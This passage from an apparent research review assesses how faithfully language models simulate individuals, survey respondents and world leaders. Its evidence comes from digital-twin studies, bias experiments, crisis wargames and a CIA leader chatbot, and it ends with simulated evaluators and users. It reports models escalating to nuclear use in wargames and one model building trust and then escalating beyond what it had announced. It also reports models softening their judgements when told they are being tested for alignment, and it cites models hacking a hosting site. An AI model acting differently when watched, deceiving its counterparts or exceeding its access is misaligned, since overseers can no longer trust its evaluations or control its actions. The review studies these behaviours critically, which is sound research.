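The simulation is off by 6.7 points on average, so its accuracy is 93%. Its six answers have a correlation of 0.96 with the senators' answers because it correctly predicts that disaster relief is popular and fuel taxes are not. But it doesn't distinguish between Ana and Cal, so a lobbyist couldn't use it to find out which senator is most open to a fuel tax.

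To remove this effect, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the prediction, which leaves deviations such as Cal's −10 on disaster relief and +10 on the fuel tax. In the data from the 19 experiments, the best twins explained only 4.4% of the variation in people's deviations. Across four datasets, the figure ranged from 1.8% to 10.8%.

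They also tested a baseline that uses no information about the person and predicts each answer from the average of other people's answers to the same question. It was more accurate than the language model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In one dataset, the twins were 89% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers, while the baseline was 93% as accurate. The 0.85 that Park and colleagues reported for their interview-based simulations is hard to interpret without a comparison to the same kind of baseline.

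When participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation in their deviations persisted, so most of it was not noise, which no simulation could predict. Six of those 61 percentage points came from a general habit of answering high or low, and the other 55 were specific to the question, like Cal's unusual liking for the fuel tax. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer recovered 58%. This is consistent with the CFO results, in which earlier answers to the same question were by far the most useful information.

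Richer personas helped a little. The twins explained 0.1% of the deviations with no personal data, 2.2% with demographics, and 4.4% with the full record. Fine-tuning on people's answers made the twins' answers vary almost as widely as people's, so the simulated population looked more realistic. But the twins then captured less than half as much of the question-specific variation as before, which made them worse matches for the people they represented.

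The baseline arguably has an unfair advantage because it relies on other people's answers to the same question, which the twins don't need. That difference matters to a company that wants to avoid running a survey, but it isn't evidence that a twin simulates a particular person. For a simulated senator, the corresponding baseline is how the rest of the party voted on the same bill, and it was hard to beat in the European Parliament too.

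A simulation can also be useful even if its accuracy is low. If a simulation rated the three senators' support for disaster relief at 70, 60 and 50, every answer would be 20 points too low, but it would rank the senators correctly. Someone choosing which senator to approach first would prefer it to the more accurate simulation.

### Framing, status quo and anchoring

A person's characteristic errors are harder to test than their opinions. Someone who sees both wordings of a framing problem may notice that they are equivalent, so researchers usually give the two wordings to different groups. This shows how biased people are on average, but not which individuals are biased.

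Pilli and Nallur (2026) used this design with 1,648 people in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. Participants chatted with a chatbot, which then gave them one of six classic decision problems. Three tested framing, and three tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place. In one of the status quo problems, a professor chooses between jobs at two colleges, and some participants read that the professor already works at one of them. Language models received each participant's demographic details and the conversation up to the choice, and had to predict what the participant chose.

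GPT-4.1's accuracy ranged from 48% to 76% depending on the problem, while guessing between two options would be right half the time. Including the conversation raised accuracy from 47% to 63% on a choice between public transport and driving, and from 62% to 76% on an investment decision. It made little difference on the other four problems. When the researchers replaced everything the participants had written with random text, accuracy barely changed, so the improvement did not come from insight into the person.

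The models were better at predicting whether a group would show a bias. With a neutral instruction, GPT-4.1 was right in 9 of 12 comparisons, while always predicting a bias would have been right in 6. But it often got the size of the bias badly wrong. The table shows effect sizes from the half of the experiment with an easy conversation beforehand. Zero means the wording made no difference, and the maximum of about 3.14 means it reversed everyone's choice.

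| Problem | People | GPT-4.1, neutral instruction | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice (framing) | 0.21 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| Public transport (framing) | 0.23 | 2.22 | 0.35 |
| College job (status quo) | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.19 |
| Investment (status quo) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 2.77 |

In the college problem, nearly all the simulated participants changed their choice when the description changed, while most of the real participants did not. Telling the model to be prone to bias brought the two framing effects closer to those seen in people, but it also created a very large status quo bias in the investment problem, where people showed almost none.

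*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* tested anchoring, which Pilli and Nallur did not. In anchoring, a number mentioned beforehand pulls a person's estimate toward it. Asked about the number of African countries, the twins mostly ignored the anchor, and with three of the models they gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time. A twin that remembers the answer doesn't need to estimate, so the result is weak evidence of how a simulated leader would treat an adviser's guess at the length of a war. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of how reasoning affects bias in language models, the models' answers mostly moved in the opposite direction from human biases, but anchoring was an exception. Models may follow an anchor only when they have to estimate because they can't recall the answer.

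The twins in *Psychometric Comparability* reproduced between 5 and 11 of 16 effects found in people, depending on the model. One of the largest failures was on omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than harm caused by doing nothing. In the standard scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but fewer than 10% of the twins did with five of the models. A simulated leader with the same flaw would be too willing to act when the real leader would hesitate.

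Studies also disagree about framing effects. GPT-4.1 exaggerated the effect, but the simulated participants in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) often chose the certain option whichever wording they saw, while people's preferences reversed. Half of the simulated effects in that study were absent or ran in the opposite direction from the human finding. A framing effect in a simulated Kennedy could therefore depend on which model simulates him. Peng and colleagues found that their twins strongly preferred the default option in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model had learned the well-known result from its training data.

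### Whether models are too rational

In several of these failures, the models seem to show better judgment than people do. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tasks. In one, players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay well at first but lose money in the long run. All five models avoided those two decks better than people did.

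In another task, players saw how many of ten boxes were red or blue and bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. The models nearly always picked the more likely colour, but people often didn't when the odds were close. People raised their bets sharply as the odds improved, while the models adjusted theirs much less. Two models bet about 90% of what they had at all odds. That strategy earned high scores, but it would poorly simulate someone who grows cautious when a decision is close.

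*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) treats a human decision as what a rational person would do plus a correction for human psychology, and argues that a model can replace people only where the correction is small. This is a reason for caution when simulating a leader known for misjudgments. But "too rational" only partly describes how models behave by default, because they can also be too generous. The same paper notes that they share money more fairly than people do and cooperate more often in games where a purely selfish player would not.

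Models can also be less rational than people. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) examined how far forecasters move their forecasts toward the latest figure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (moving all the way).

| | Stable conditions | Unstable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal response | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |

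The paper concludes that models are on average closer to the ideal than people. This held in stable conditions, where people overreacted to noise. In unstable conditions, people were almost exactly right, and all four models reacted too little. The models were slower to respond than people in both settings, which helps only when little has really changed.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) simulated 391 British participants who read Reddit comments on three topics and then reconsidered their views. The simulated participants changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and they took neutral positions too often. The simulated central bankers similarly changed interest rates by too little, which in a crisis is probably a more serious flaw than being too logical.

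More capable models don't reliably fix these problems. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 Nano simulated people better than the full GPT-4.1, and that extended reasoning did not improve GPT-5. With Pilli and Nallur's neutral instruction, GPT-5 was right about whether a bias was present in only 4 of 12 comparisons. Newer models sometimes do better, though. The newest DeepSeek model in *Psychometric Comparability* reproduced 11 of the 16 human effects, compared with 7 for its predecessors.

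### What carries over to famous leaders

The CFO study suggests that a simulation works best when the leader has faced nearly the same question several times. A central banker's earlier votes or a legislator's record on similar bills can provide those earlier answers. A president in a first nuclear crisis has no such record, even if the archive holds millions of his words, so he is more like a CFO who has never taken the survey. Ahn and colleagues found a similar limit. Their twins captured a fair amount of what was distinctive about people's support for policies, but almost nothing of what was distinctive about their answers to most other questions.

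Results for survey participants may understate how well a model can simulate a famous leader such as Kennedy, because its training data contain a great deal about him and nothing about most participants. Leaders also tend to be educated and well off, like the people whom the twins represented best. But the twins were less accurate for people outside the political centre, and their answers correlated less strongly with people's own answers on political questions.

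The bigger difference is that a leader's record is public and curated. The CFOs answered in confidence, with little reason to impress anyone. A president gives speeches to voters, allies and opponents, and writes memoirs to defend past decisions. A persona built from these sources may predict the president's next speech better than the next decision. The twins were less accurate on questions where some answers looked more respectable than others, and leaders face pressure to sound respectable in almost everything they say in public.

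The CEO study used this kind of public material but had no private answers to check it against. The CFO study did have private answers, but it predicted them mainly from earlier private answers. Researchers could combine the two designs by recruiting retired central bankers or ministers. Each would privately answer several dozen new policy questions, and a model would predict the answers from that person's public record alone. Former colleagues would answer the same questions, and their average answers could serve as the baseline. A month later, participants would answer some questions again to measure their consistency, and reworded versions of others to test for framing effects. With enough reworded questions, the researchers could estimate how prone each official was to framing, which the group experiments cannot do.

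## Crisis games with human experts, and leader simulators in intelligence work

In a wargame, people play the officials or commanders in an invented crisis. If experts and language models play the same game, researchers can compare their choices even though the crisis never happened. The comparison can test whether a model's decisions change at all when the prompt changes whom it is playing. That is more basic than fidelity to a particular leader, which a comparison with a group of experts can't measure.

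### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 107 national security experts play a US–China crisis game in 21 teams, then ran the same game with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each team advised the US president. In the first move, Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near Taiwan, and the team recommends when the carrier group may fire and how far to trust a new AI-controlled weapon. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. In the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, regardless of what the team advised, and the team chooses among responses ranging from diplomacy to invasion.

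One model played all six members of each team. It received descriptions of the players based on the experts' survey answers, wrote out their discussion and stated the team's choices. Of the 21 possible actions in the two moves, GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequency of choice on 13 and GPT-4 on 8. A match means the difference was not statistically significant, and with 21 human teams the researchers could have missed a fairly large one.

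Both models favoured "hold fire unless fired upon" more than the experts did, but they also gave the weapon more freedom. GPT-3.5 tended to let it pick targets and fire by itself, while GPT-4 let it pick targets but left the firing to a person. GPT-3.5 was more violent than GPT-4, firing on Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often. It fired on them more often when the prompt included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalation. The top priority, protecting American lives, may have led it to shoot first.

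The simulated discussions did not resemble the experts'. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to debate. Including the dialogue nonetheless made the models' choices more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts' choices, but with dialogue the models also chose more actions than the experts did.

### Pacifists and sociopaths

Changing the mix of players' backgrounds, such as profession, age and gender, made no significant difference to any action. Lamparth and colleagues then described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath. Neither model's advice to the president changed significantly in either move, so the choices evidently reflected the models' defaults rather than the players' described personalities.

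This seems to contradict *WarAgent*, where instructions about temperament did change the outcome. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. *WarAgent*'s prompts included instructions on how to act, whereas Lamparth and colleagues listed the labels among facts about six people who were playing officials under presidential orders. A leader's biography is also a list of facts, so a model could be given the fact that a president was hot-tempered without ever making him act on it.

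GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also old models, and newer ones may respond more to such labels. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a wargame platform built by In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA helped to found. Answers from Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned toward negotiation even when this contradicted the persona, and GPT-3.5's did so to a lesser degree. In a later game with GPT-4o, an assistant called the Aggressor produced a detailed list of military strategies, though a player had just asked it for military options. Brennan and colleagues report that larger models often capture a persona's nuances better, but they give no measurements.

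### Six newer models in classroom exercises

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on four exercises that instructors had designed for graduate students. The exercises covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The table shows how often each model made the same choice as the students.

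| Model | Round one (63 decisions) | Round two (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 26.2% |
| Mistral 3 | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25.4% | 22.5% |

Solopova and colleagues report no baseline for guessing. Each menu had three to six options, so random choices would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, depending on the menu. In round two, no model clearly did better than that. The 54% figure is also hard to judge because they don't report how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other.

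The researchers interpret the fall between rounds as a sign that models change their strategies differently from people as a crisis becomes more complicated. Two features of the study's design could also explain it. The wildfire exercise, where models and students agreed most, had only one round, so it raised only the round-one scores. The students also discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas under the published prompt the models give both rounds in one answer. The models apparently had to choose their second moves without knowing what anyone else had done in the first.

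That prompt describes the model as an experienced think tank analyst and has it choose for every country in turn, so it doesn't ask the model to be a leader either. About a third of each model's explanations rested mainly on stability and de-escalation, across players that included Russia, China and the United States. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models have a cooperative outlook and may struggle to represent leaders who think in terms of power.

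The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o labelled the explanations, the paper gives no comparable breakdown of the students' reasons, and one of its tables classes de-escalation as a strategic theme rather than a cooperative one. If the conclusion is right, though, a simulated Vladimir Putin might choose a plausible action but justify it as a UN mediator would, and counting matching actions would miss this failure of reasoning fidelity.

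### Leaders of invented nuclear powers

A model that talks about stability can still escalate. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. The leaders could announce one intention and then do something else, and they remembered how their opponent had behaved. Leaders used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost every game and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in three-quarters of them. Strategic bombing of civilian populations was rare, happening a couple of times by accident and once by choice.

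The same role produced three quite different leaders:

- Claude usually kept its word while the stakes were low, then used the trust it had earned to escalate further than it had announced.
- GPT-5.2 was passive and tried to limit casualties, so its opponents learned to push past it. When the game had a deadline, it launched sudden and devastating nuclear attacks.
- Gemini cultivated an image of unpredictability, which Payne compares to Richard Nixon's "madman" theory.

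No humans played these games, so the results don't measure how faithfully a model simulates anyone. But they show how easily a researcher could mistake a model's default behavior for an accurate simulation of a leader. A researcher who cast Gemini as Nixon might attribute its brinkmanship to the persona, although Gemini might play any other president the same way. GPT-5.2 could pass for a patient leader until the scenario included a deadline. Researchers would therefore need to test each model with and without the persona under the same deadline.

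In 21 games, no model chose any of the menu's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. A model with this default would have to depart from it to simulate Kennedy's offer to remove the missiles from Turkey.

### How a test changes the judgement

The default can also change when a model is told it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts set each of five forecasts, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, to low or high, giving 32 combinations. Every model judged each combination ten times with the ordinary prompt and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added.

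The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.8 to almost zero. The sentence also changed which forecasts mattered. The table shows how strongly each forecast affected the answer, in standard deviations, ignoring whether it made war more or less attractive.

| Forecast | Ordinary prompt | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
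| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The probability of success carried the most weight for 17 of the 20 models under the ordinary prompt, but adding the sentence made civilian victims the heaviest factor for 12. This shift came mainly from a drop in the weight given to success and domestic support. The small rise in the weight given to civilian victims could be chance, and the weight given to military deaths fell.

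Chupilkin treats the change as a reaction to being evaluated and does not claim that the models were deceptive. The sentence may also work as an instruction, because it specifies which values the answer should reflect. A useful control would be to tell the model that it is being tested on how closely it resembles a particular head of state. If willingness to go to war fell just as much, the mention of a test would be the likely cause.

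Either explanation creates a problem for scoring simulated leaders. If a researcher mentions an evaluation in the persona prompt but leaves it out when measuring the default, a 13-point drop in willingness to fight could look like the leader's restraint. Reasoning fidelity would suffer too, because the prompt alone can turn a simulated leader who cares most about winning into one who cares most about civilians.

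Chupilkin's models were reluctant to start a war even with the ordinary prompt, while Payne's leaders used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. The tasks were very different, since Chupilkin asked for a single judgement about a war of choice and Payne put the models in a crisis that was already escalating. A model doesn't seem to have one default level of aggression that a researcher could measure once and then subtract from other results.

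### What makes models escalate

Researchers disagree about where the escalation comes from. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even when Red had new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

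League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the objectives a game sets rather than on the model's disposition. They contrast this with Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie's explanation that training data contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times and acknowledge that their results can't show which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since players could invent both their own moves and their own goals.

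Payne's results give some support to both explanations. Three models behaved differently in the same role, which suggests that the differences come from the models, but a deadline greatly changed GPT-5.2's behavior without any change to its training. The explanations are compatible, because a model could have learned a great deal about coercion and use it mainly when the prompt gives it something to win.

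A better experiment would have both models and human experts play four versions of one game, with and without a set objective and with and without a menu of moves. If the experts also used nuclear weapons when told to settle the dispute on their own terms, the escalation would be a result of the game's design and not evidence that models are unusually aggressive. Human players are still an imperfect standard because, as League and Dawson point out, wargames encourage people to act more than real life does.

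For simulated leaders, the dispute is also about who writes the objective. An analyst who builds a persona of a foreign president must describe what the president wants. If the phrase "wants to regain the disputed province" is enough to make the simulated president start a war, the result mostly reflects the analyst's wording.

### Whether models should play at all

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play a matrix wargame as professionals do. In these games, players argue for moves they invent and a referee decides what happens. Cohen argues that professional wargames exist to study how people reach decisions, and that the ending often matters less than the discussion before it. A model has no personal grudge against another player, doesn't forget as people do, and draws on more information than any official could.

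The point about information agrees with the evidence on digital twins, which knew facts that the people they simulated did not. The point about grudges is less decisive, because a prompt can supply a grudge, although it is hard to get the model to act on it, as the pacifists and sociopaths showed. Cohen also asks whether a model would keep secrets or obey the rules, citing a recent hack by OpenAI models of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. This concern is a good reason to restrict what such a player can access, but it has little bearing on whether the player resembles a person.

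Defenders of AI wargaming usually begin by pointing to the weaknesses of human games. Experts are expensive, so most games run only once or a few times, with players whose backgrounds and moods nobody can control. League and Dawson want games designed like experiments and run enough times to distinguish an effect from chance. Lamparth and colleagues advise caution about replacing human advice with models, but think governments could use models to test more ways of avoiding accidental escalation. Brennan and colleagues count hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as an advantage because a game about fictional countries needs plausible invented detail.

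Running more games would not answer Cohen's main objection. If a model behaves differently from the officials it represents, a thousand games will only measure the model's behavior more precisely.

League and Dawson have another argument that does meet the objection. They expect AI systems to inform national security decisions, so a realistic game should include AI in that role. The model would then play itself, as an adviser, and wouldn't have to resemble anyone. Cohen allows an exception for people who expect models to replace human judgement in strategic decisions, so the two sides are closer on this use than their titles suggest. They disagree most about using a model in place of a human decision-maker, as a leader simulation does.

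### The CIA's virtual leaders

According to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), which reprints a New York Times report, the CIA spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It helps analysts profile leaders, which they do by combining secret intelligence with public information. The report doesn't identify the model, the leaders or the material behind each persona. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had put the tool into use. No one appears to have published a figure for its accuracy.

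Later official accounts describe AI at the agency in more general terms. In April 2026, deputy director Michael Ellis said AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not think for them (Defense One, 2026). The agency's journal has no obvious assessment of the chatbot either. The contents lists of *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 70, No. 1 (Extracts, March 2026)* and *Vol. 70, No. 2 (Extracts, June 2026)* include three articles on AI, but none has a title about simulated leaders.

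The closest work in the journal is the December 2025 article by Brennan and colleagues, two of whom worked in the CIA's digital innovation directorate. They modelled some *Snow Globe* personas on historical foreign leaders, using descriptions of their politics and leadership style from sites such as Wikipedia. They found that adding personas could significantly change the course of a game, but they did not compare the personas' decisions with the leaders' own.

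Their figures come from a separate game in April 2025, in which six people used AI assistants. The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, and everyone who answered the survey agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said it had suggested an option they hadn't considered, which is impossible with six respondents, so probably only four answered. Their impressions are not evidence that a virtual president would decide as the real one does.

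The CIA's tool could have an advantage over every published simulation, because secret reports may reveal what a leader says in private. The finance chiefs' private answers were far better predictors than descriptions of their jobs and companies. But analysts use the tool by talking to it, and interviews were poor predictors of how the characters in *ANIMASK* acted.

The agency could test the tool much as one study has assessed its human analysts. *Intelligence Advantage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), examines profiles the CIA wrote before African leaders met US presidents between 1961 and 1987. It compares 34 intelligence reports with 63 memos, public statements and press reports. The analysts explained well why leaders wanted to stay out of the Cold War blocs, but they repeatedly failed to foresee discussions of Berlin in the 1960s and Lebanon in the 1980s.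 CSIS also asked chatbots, apparently in 2024, what President William Ruto of Kenya might raise in Washington, and judged the answers "unexceptional to unacceptable".

Officials who meet a visiting leader learn which topics the leader raises. The CIA could record the chatbot's predictions before each visit and check whether they were more accurate than those of analysts who had not used it. A simple baseline would be the list of topics from the leader's previous meeting, since some topics, such as a request for aid, are easy to predict.

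If the tool builds its personas from the agency's own profiles, they may also reproduce the analysts' mistakes. In the 1980s, the CIA was so preoccupied with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, that it repeatedly told President Reagan to expect the leaders of Senegal and Togo to bring it up. CSIS found no sign in the available records that either of them did. A virtual president of Togo built from those profiles would probably have brought up Upper Volta, and the analysts could have taken this as confirmation of their view.

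## Simulated people as evaluators, red-teamers and stand-ins for overseers

CIA analysts talk to simulated leaders to learn about the real ones. AI developers mostly use simulated people to test and supervise other AI systems, because real people are expensive and can't read millions of outputs. An evaluator judges, for example, a job application or an assistant's answer. A red-teamer tries to provoke a system into misbehaving so that its developers can fix the fault. A stand-in for an overseer predicts whether a particular responsible person would approve what a system is about to do, and the system acts on the prediction.

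These uses need different kinds of fidelity. Simulated evaluators have to reproduce the spread of human judgments. If 60 people in 100 accept an answer and 40 find it offensive, a hundred simulated evaluators who all accept it match the majority but miss the disagreement. Simulated red-teamers need to cover as much unusual behavior as possible, but they don't have to match anyone, because a fault is real no matter who finds it. A stand-in for an overseer has to match one person, especially on decisions where that person would choose differently from the model's default.

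### Historical figures as recruiters

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) had a small Llama 3.1 model act as a recruiter for 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each one, the model chose which of two equally qualified candidates, Mr X or Ms X, to call for an interview. It then chose again from the perspective of 99 historical figures, taken from a US television network's 1999 list of the most influential people of the millennium.

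The model chose the woman 41% of the time without a persona, 99% of the time as the women's rights advocate Mary Wollstonecraft, and 94% of the time as Eleanor Roosevelt. A name in the prompt can therefore greatly change an evaluator's verdicts. But the study can't show whether any of these verdicts are faithful, because there is no record of whom Wollstonecraft would have interviewed for an accounting job in India.

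Some of the personas look doubtful. Wollstonecraft's preferred the woman for nearly every job, but her argument that women should have the same education as men doesn't imply that preference. Her persona resembles a caricature, as some of the simulated far-right legislators did. All but four of the figures made the model more likely to choose the woman than it was by default, including men such as Johann Gutenberg and Peter the Great, who lived when few employers would have considered her. The figures whom the model rated as more open to new experience chose women more often. The model may be turning a general image of an admired, open-minded person into a modern attitude to hiring.

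The percentages also exclude cases where the model declined to choose. It declined for 6% of advertisements without a persona, 48% with the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger, 57% with Joseph Stalin and 99% with Adolf Hitler. For the most controversial figures, many responses therefore come from the model's safety training and provide no information about the person.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that a policymaker could compare many personas and pick the one whose recommendations are fairest. They don't claim that the personas are accurate. Stalin's persona did best on one of their measures, spreading men and women most evenly across occupations after the researchers adjusted the results so that half the choices were women. A policymaker can use the persona this way even if Stalin would have chosen differently, but someone who wanted his opinion would need the persona to be accurate.

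A persona can also make an evaluator less competent. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) tested models on 24 sets of reasoning problems under personas such as "a physically-disabled person". GPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average with that persona than with an able-bodied one, often because it declined to answer and cited the disability. When asked directly, it answered that disability is unrelated to mathematical ability. GPT-4 Turbo showed such effects for fewer personas, and current models may show them for even fewer. Anyone who uses a persona as an evaluator should still check that it can do the task as well as the person could.

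### Personas for the agent that decides

When several models discuss a case, the decision-maker's persona can matter more than the evidence. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a seven-member spine surgery department and gave it 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The case reports and risk assessments were identical in every run. Only the prompts for the chair, who makes the decision, and the deputy chair changed. Each version of the department discussed each case three times.

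| Chair's persona | Decided to operate now | All three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% |

Nearly every decision included surgery at some point, so the personas mostly changed its timing. In a smaller test, switching models changed the results by 3 to 20 percentage points, less than the autocratic and avoidant personas did.

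Developers sometimes treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign that a system is reliable. The last column shows why it can mislead. The autocratic chair chose to operate now in 56 of 60 runs and ordered more tests in the other 4. If it had made those choices at random, without looking at the cases, the chance of three matching runs would have been:

(56/60)³ + (4/60)³ ≈ 0.81

The observed 85% is barely higher. An evaluator that nearly always gives the same verdict will agree with itself, whatever it is judging.

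One patient, a 75-year-old man with worsening balance, had both a compressed spinal cord and signs of excess fluid in the brain. Without a persona, the chair reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the fluid. The man's real doctors also performed that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse and they later had to drain the fluid. Bai and colleagues don't treat the real treatment as the correct answer, and one case proves little, but the autocratic chair's consistency here was not a sign of careful judgement.

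The main experiment gave the chairs rules of conduct, such as an instruction to decide quickly. Bai and colleagues also tried describing only the chair's personality, which is closer to what a leader's biography contains. The autocratic personality alone had 57% of the rules' effect on decisions to operate now, and the avoidant one had 76%. So personality descriptions can change decisions, although the labels "pacifist" and "sociopath" made no significant difference in the Taiwan crisis game. The results may differ because Bai and colleagues used newer models, or because their description applied to the one agent with the power to decide.

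But the personality descriptions reproduced only some of the behavior. The autocratic chair was described as tending to stop weighing evidence once he has formed a view, yet he left no more warning signs unaddressed than the chair without a persona did. With explicit rules, he left many more. The avoidant chair delayed and ordered extra tests, but he seldom pushed the decision onto the patient's family unless he was given explicit rules to do so. The missing behaviors would all break professional norms, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training may suppress them. If so, a model simulating a president who ignored his advisers might decide quickly, as he did, but still answer each of their warnings.

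### A twin that judges for its owner

The clinical chairs represent types of people, whereas *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a digital twin can judge on behalf of one real individual. The researchers used recorded video calls between strangers, who had afterwards rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. They built twins of 710 people from each person's other calls, had the twins of 355 pairs talk to each other, and asked each twin how much it liked its partner.

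With simulated conversations, the two twins' average rating correlated at 0.28 with the two people's average rating. When the model read a transcript of the real call instead, the correlation was 0.32, so the simulation kept most of what the model could have learned from the real conversation. Substituting another pair's simulated conversation removed the correlation. A simple statistical model that used questionnaires and each person's ratings from earlier calls, but no conversation, did about as well (0.33).

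The twins did much worse at representing individual owners. They identified which member of a pair had liked the other more only 53 to 54% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. They also rated too harshly, averaging 4.3 to 4.5 compared with the people's 6.0.

Making the twins sound more like their owners made no significant difference in the planned test. In a later exploratory round, it reduced the correlation from 0.28 to 0.09, apparently because the altered twins kept repeating whole sentences. Telling a twin its owner's average past rating fixed the harshness, but the twin then relied too heavily on that number. When the researchers supplied another person's average instead, the twin's ratings had almost no correlation with its owner's.

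Treating judgement as a separate problem did help. Ye and colleagues trained a small statistical model on 574 other calls to combine the twin's answers to seven questions, such as whether it had enjoyed the call, with the owner's questionnaire and past ratings. This raised the correlation for pairs to 0.38. The model also identified which person had liked the other more in about 61% of cases, but it did equally well on that question without the twin's answers. The information about the individual came from the person's own earlier judgements, as it did for the finance chiefs.

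Liking a stranger is very different from approving a policy, and the study had only one to three past ratings from each person. An overseer with thousands of recorded decisions would give such a model far more to learn from. The result suggests that a developer should use those records to train and test a model that predicts the overseer's decisions before considering whether it talks like the overseer.

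### Simulated users who are too easy to please

Developers also use personas as customers or students who talk to an AI assistant and then rate it. Several studies have compared these simulated users with real ones, and the results depend on what the researchers measured.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) has the most favourable result. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people used an assistant for mathematics tutoring or for writing a document. When simulated users were given a profile of a real user's background and writing style, their ratings correlated with human judgements on both tasks, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The researchers conclude that such simulators are a practical alternative to human evaluation.

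*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on the same 165 tasks from a standard test in which an AI agent handles customers' requests. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and they lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback across eight aspects of quality than real people did.

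The two findings are compatible, because simulated users can correctly pick the better of two assistants and still give a false impression of whether either is ready for the public. The tasks also differed, and a student working through a problem has less reason to get angry than a customer whose refund has failed.

The choice of simulator can also change the score. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the same agent's success rate differed by almost 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. A developer who changed both the agent and the simulated customer between two tests could easily mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent. The study also found that success rates with real American participants typically differed from those with simulated users by about 15 points.

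These results resemble the simulated justices' failure to object to outrageous remarks. But Ye and colleagues' twins were harsher than people, so a developer can't assume that simulated judges are always too generous and subtract a fixed amount from their scores, but has to measure the error for each task.

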